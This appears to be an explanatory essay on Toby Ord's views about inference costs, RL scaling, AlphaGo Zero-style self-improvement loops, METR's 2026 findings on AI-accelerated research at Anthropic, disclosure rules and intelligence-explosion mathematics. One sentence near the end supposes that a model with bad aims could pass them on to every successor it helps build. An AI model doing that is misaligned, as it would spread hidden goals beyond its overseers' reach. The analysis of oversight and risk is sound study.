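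One large model is therefore enough for the rule to cover a company like Anthropic, even if most of its models are below the threshold. If Claude Mythos Preview took about 10^27 FLOP, as Greenblatt guesses, Anthropic easily qualifies. A rival that got similar results from several models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not qualify, whatever its revenue. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the threshold on a company's total spending on AI compute, including RL and research, instead of its largest training run. That rule would still not cover a small company that published a capable open-weight model, so regulators would also need capability tests for that case.

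## Whether heavier inference slows or speeds the arrival of risk

In his February 2025 essay, Ord argued that whether heavier inference slows or speeds the arrival of risk depends on who uses it. If customers use it, powerful AI arrives at a high price and in few copies, which gives governments some warning. If AI companies use it to train better models, progress could speed up, and outsiders might not find out until those models go on sale.

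### How expensive AI could buy time

Based on earlier trends, Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than the people they replaced. A company could then hire them out at a large profit and use the money to buy chips to run more copies, which would earn still more. The high launch prices described above would weaken this loop and leave time to study the system before it changed much.

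Weak returns to RL would delay the risk in a second way. If companies can afford only one or two more tenfold increases, as Ord came to think in late 2025, scaling will soon contribute less to progress and the most dangerous systems will arrive later.

A high price deters customers more than it deters the company that built the system. Ord gives the example of a system that costs $10,000 an hour. Almost nobody would pay that much for ordinary software work, but running it around the clock for a week would cost its developer about $1.7 million. If that week's research made a $200 million training run 1% cheaper, the company would save $2 million, more than it had spent. An expensive system could therefore speed up AI research well before it affected other jobs.

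There is also little sign that the loop between revenue and chips has weakened. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covered. Revenue isn't profit, but it helps companies pay for more compute.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

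Ord's case for faster progress depends on a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplifying a model means letting it use more inference so that it gives better answers. Distilling means training a new model to give those better answers without the extra inference. Several researchers arrived at the idea independently in 2017. DeepMind used it that year in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

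AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network that took a position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. On its own, the network played by something like intuition. DeepMind then repeated three steps.

1. It amplified the network with a search program, which called the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies. Two copies of this stronger player played 25,000 games against each other.
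2. It distilled the results by training the network further. The network learned to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the final outcome of each game.
3. It put the improved network into the search program, which made the search stronger too, and started again.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that took months to train and beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. If each round took 25,000 games, it went through 1,160 rounds, or about one every 50 minutes.

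| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

The last row matters most for Ord's argument. Without any search, the trained network played at about the level of a human professional, so much of what the search had found was now available with almost no compute per move. But the network never played as well alone as it did with search, so the best play still required more compute at inference. The gap was 2,130 Elo points, which implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version that searched, since a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

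### What would have to hold for language models

With language models, a developer might start with GPT-4o, amplify it by letting it reason at length, as o1 does, and then train a new model to give the same final answers without writing out the reasoning. The new model can then reason at length from a higher starting level. If this works, the developer pays for the reasoning once, instead of customers paying for it with every answer.

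Each round could use far less compute than pre-training. If a round needed 10 million answers of 10,000 tokens each (invented figures), it would generate 100 billion tokens. A model of GPT-4's size was trained on about ten trillion tokens, a hundred times as many, and generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. The round would use about 0.3% of the pre-training compute, and a hundred rounds about a third. Nobody knows whether 10 million answers would be enough.

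Longer thinking would also have to improve the answers, and the developer would have to be able to tell which answers are better. In Go, the rules determine who won, and a computer can check many proofs and programs. Ord suggests that a company could get good essays by generating many, editing them over several rounds and keeping only the most original and insightful ones with the fewest detectable errors. But a model would probably have to do most of the judging, and if its taste were poor, each round of training would pass that taste on to the next model.

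The new model also has to absorb what it learns. Some problems may be solvable only with written working, and Ord worried that each new model might need many more parameters than the last. He thought the process might also level off early, need too many rounds, or take years of engineering. He wrote that it was "not at all clear" whether it would work, but that AlphaGo Zero showed a small team could improve a system rapidly this way.

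Companies do train on their own models' output. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes one round of something like this loop. The company trained a model with RL, collected about 600,000 of its correct and readable solutions, and used them with other material to retrain the original base model before another stage of RL. But the solutions included the chain of thought, so the new model learned to reason at length rather than to solve problems without written reasoning. Epoch AI has measured models' growing ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which is closer to what Ord described. But RL doesn't seem to drive that trend, so it isn't good evidence that the loop is running.

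Ord also described a more modest possibility, that reasoning models could write high-quality text for the next pre-training run. He thought companies might be short of good text even though the indexed web held about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level model needed. As evidence, he cited court documents in which Meta's Llama 3 team called a library of pirated books essential for matching the best models. Model-written text could help explain why OpenAI's pre-training improved so quickly in 2026, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of its training data came from models.

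### What outsiders learn about internal models

If a company improves its models this way, it may use its best one internally for months before anyone outside can try it. Ord feared that the public and lawmakers would then judge AI by weaker systems, that lawmakers would pass weaker rules as a result, and that the eventual release would come as a greater shock. He pointed out that the EU's compute threshold would cover such a model but that, on his reading in February 2025, the company would face oversight only once it deployed the model. He therefore wanted companies to disclose what their current models can do and what they plan to build next.

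The law now goes somewhat further, because the EU's duty to notify the Commission can apply before training ends. But a notification mainly shows that a large model exists. Later training by the same company counts as part of the same model, so a large improvement might not lead to a new notification. It is less clear how far the EU's other duties apply to a model that a company never puts on the market.

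California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they release it, so state officials may get some warning that voters and most researchers won't.

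Anthropic has gone beyond this by publishing reports on the risk that AI will automate the company's research and letting METR review them. In the first reviews, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and coarse questions in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

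Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

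The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

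This episode supports Ord's call for disclosure but also shows a difficulty with it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since evidence of what is speeding up research may help competitors do the same. A law could partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish test results and rates of progress, but to share details of their methods only with a regulator.

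### The pace of progress to late 2026

METR's assessment is also the best evidence on whether progress has slowed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

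According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was growth in Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Measurement | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

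METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

These figures count especially strongly against the predicted slowdown because the comparison period includes the arrival of o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, when Ord thought companies were getting large one-off gains from cheap RL and longer thinking. Progress should have slowed as those gains ran out, but it apparently sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

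Forecasts have changed too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers. It defines a company as having a "superhuman AI researcher" when the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

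These forecasts had been getting shorter before METR's report. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's forecasts had shortened only slightly more, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November update was much larger because the group calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%.

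The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
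| Keep only model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent of each other. Several depend on data from Anthropic, and the group says METR's report influenced it more than any other source. If METR's estimate is too high, the forecasts will be too early.

The group had also underestimated progress before it saw METR's report. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to four.

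Ord's prediction of "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 was therefore wrong, at least for tasks with clear answers. Much of METR's evidence comes from well-defined tasks, where Ord always expected RL to work best, so progress on less well-defined work could have been slower. It is too early to test his prediction of a larger slowdown from 2027.

There is much less evidence about why progress continued. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is compatible with Ord's claim that each step of progress from compute alone takes exponentially more compute. If researchers find better methods twice as fast, capability can accelerate even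 while the returns to compute stay poor.

It is also unclear how much compute is involved. A higher score on an index doesn't show whether the model used more tokens to get it, and Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its AI systems use in research. Using AI for that research is a form of inference inside the company, so Ord was right that internal inference could be the more important kind. But it differs from AlphaGo Zero's loop, in which the system supplied the examples that its successor learned from. AI that helps to write code and run experiments improves the methods of training instead.

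### When a feedback loop runs away

Ord returned to self-improvement in August 2026 with *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Economists often model the process with an equation for the rate at which capability, A, grows:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r measures how much a more capable system speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is even slightly greater than 1, capability in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In practice, this would mean extremely fast growth until some limit stopped it.

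Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when a model has to help build its successor before the successor can help build the next one. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If this time never falls below some fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

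Suppose capability doubles in each round, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, and what happens if no round can take less than a month.

| Round | Capability (start = 1) | Finished, if rounds keep shortening | Finished, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
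| 2 | 4 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 6 | 64 | 23.6 months | 24.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 24 months | 28.5 months |

If rounds had no minimum length, infinitely many would finish within 24 months. With a minimum, growth settles at a doubling every month, which falls short of a singularity but is still about a 4,000-fold increase each year. Ord doesn't find this reassuring. He notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, society would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

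Ord expects a minimum because different parts of AI development take such different lengths of time. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone probably won't improve it very much. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. AlphaGo Zero levelled off even though its rounds were very short, so a quick loop isn't enough if there is little left to learn.

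For the same reason, we can't tell from recent growth whether an explosion has started. Cotra notes that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's mathematics suggests caution about assuming that it will compound. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't lead to a singularity if it continued in the same way. METR's result could be the start of such a pattern or a one-time doubling of speed. To help distinguish the two, Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and RL.

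Faster progress would be dangerous in any case. Ord thinks AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would give people fewer chances to learn from the harm weaker systems do. A model with bad aims could also pass them on to every model it helped to build.

### Whether Ord's view moved

Ord published his own forecast for the arrival of "transformative" AI in *Broad Timelines* on 18 March 2026. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave a median date of 2038, an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years.

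His main argument was that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. At the time, even Kokotajlo, known for early forecasts, gave an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI as good as top experts. Ord compared a government that ignored the early dates to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes it won't. But he also thought people working on AI risk were neglecting projects that take five years or more. If a book takes five years to have an effect, the chance that it arrives too late would reduce its expected value by only about a fifth.

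Ord's expected date doesn't seem to have moved much during 2026. He still gave 2038 in July, when he also thought self-improvement would probably not cause an explosion. His August essay made runaway growth look harder but didn't rule out a dangerous speed-up. In February 2025 he had called the self-improvement loop a plausible route to much more powerful systems but was unsure whether it would work. He has since developed his reasons more than he has changed his conclusion.

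All of this came before METR's November report. By Ord's reasoning, he should now move towards earlier dates, because some of the experts he weighed have changed their minds. Someone might give a quarter of the weight to the AI Futures forecasters, using 50% as the middle of their range for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028, and the rest to Ord's March forecast, which puts the chance of transformative AI by then at less than 10%. Leaving aside the difference in definitions, the combined chance is between 12% and 20%. That is high enough to justify urgent preparation, but it leaves at least an 80% chance that slower projects will have time to matter.
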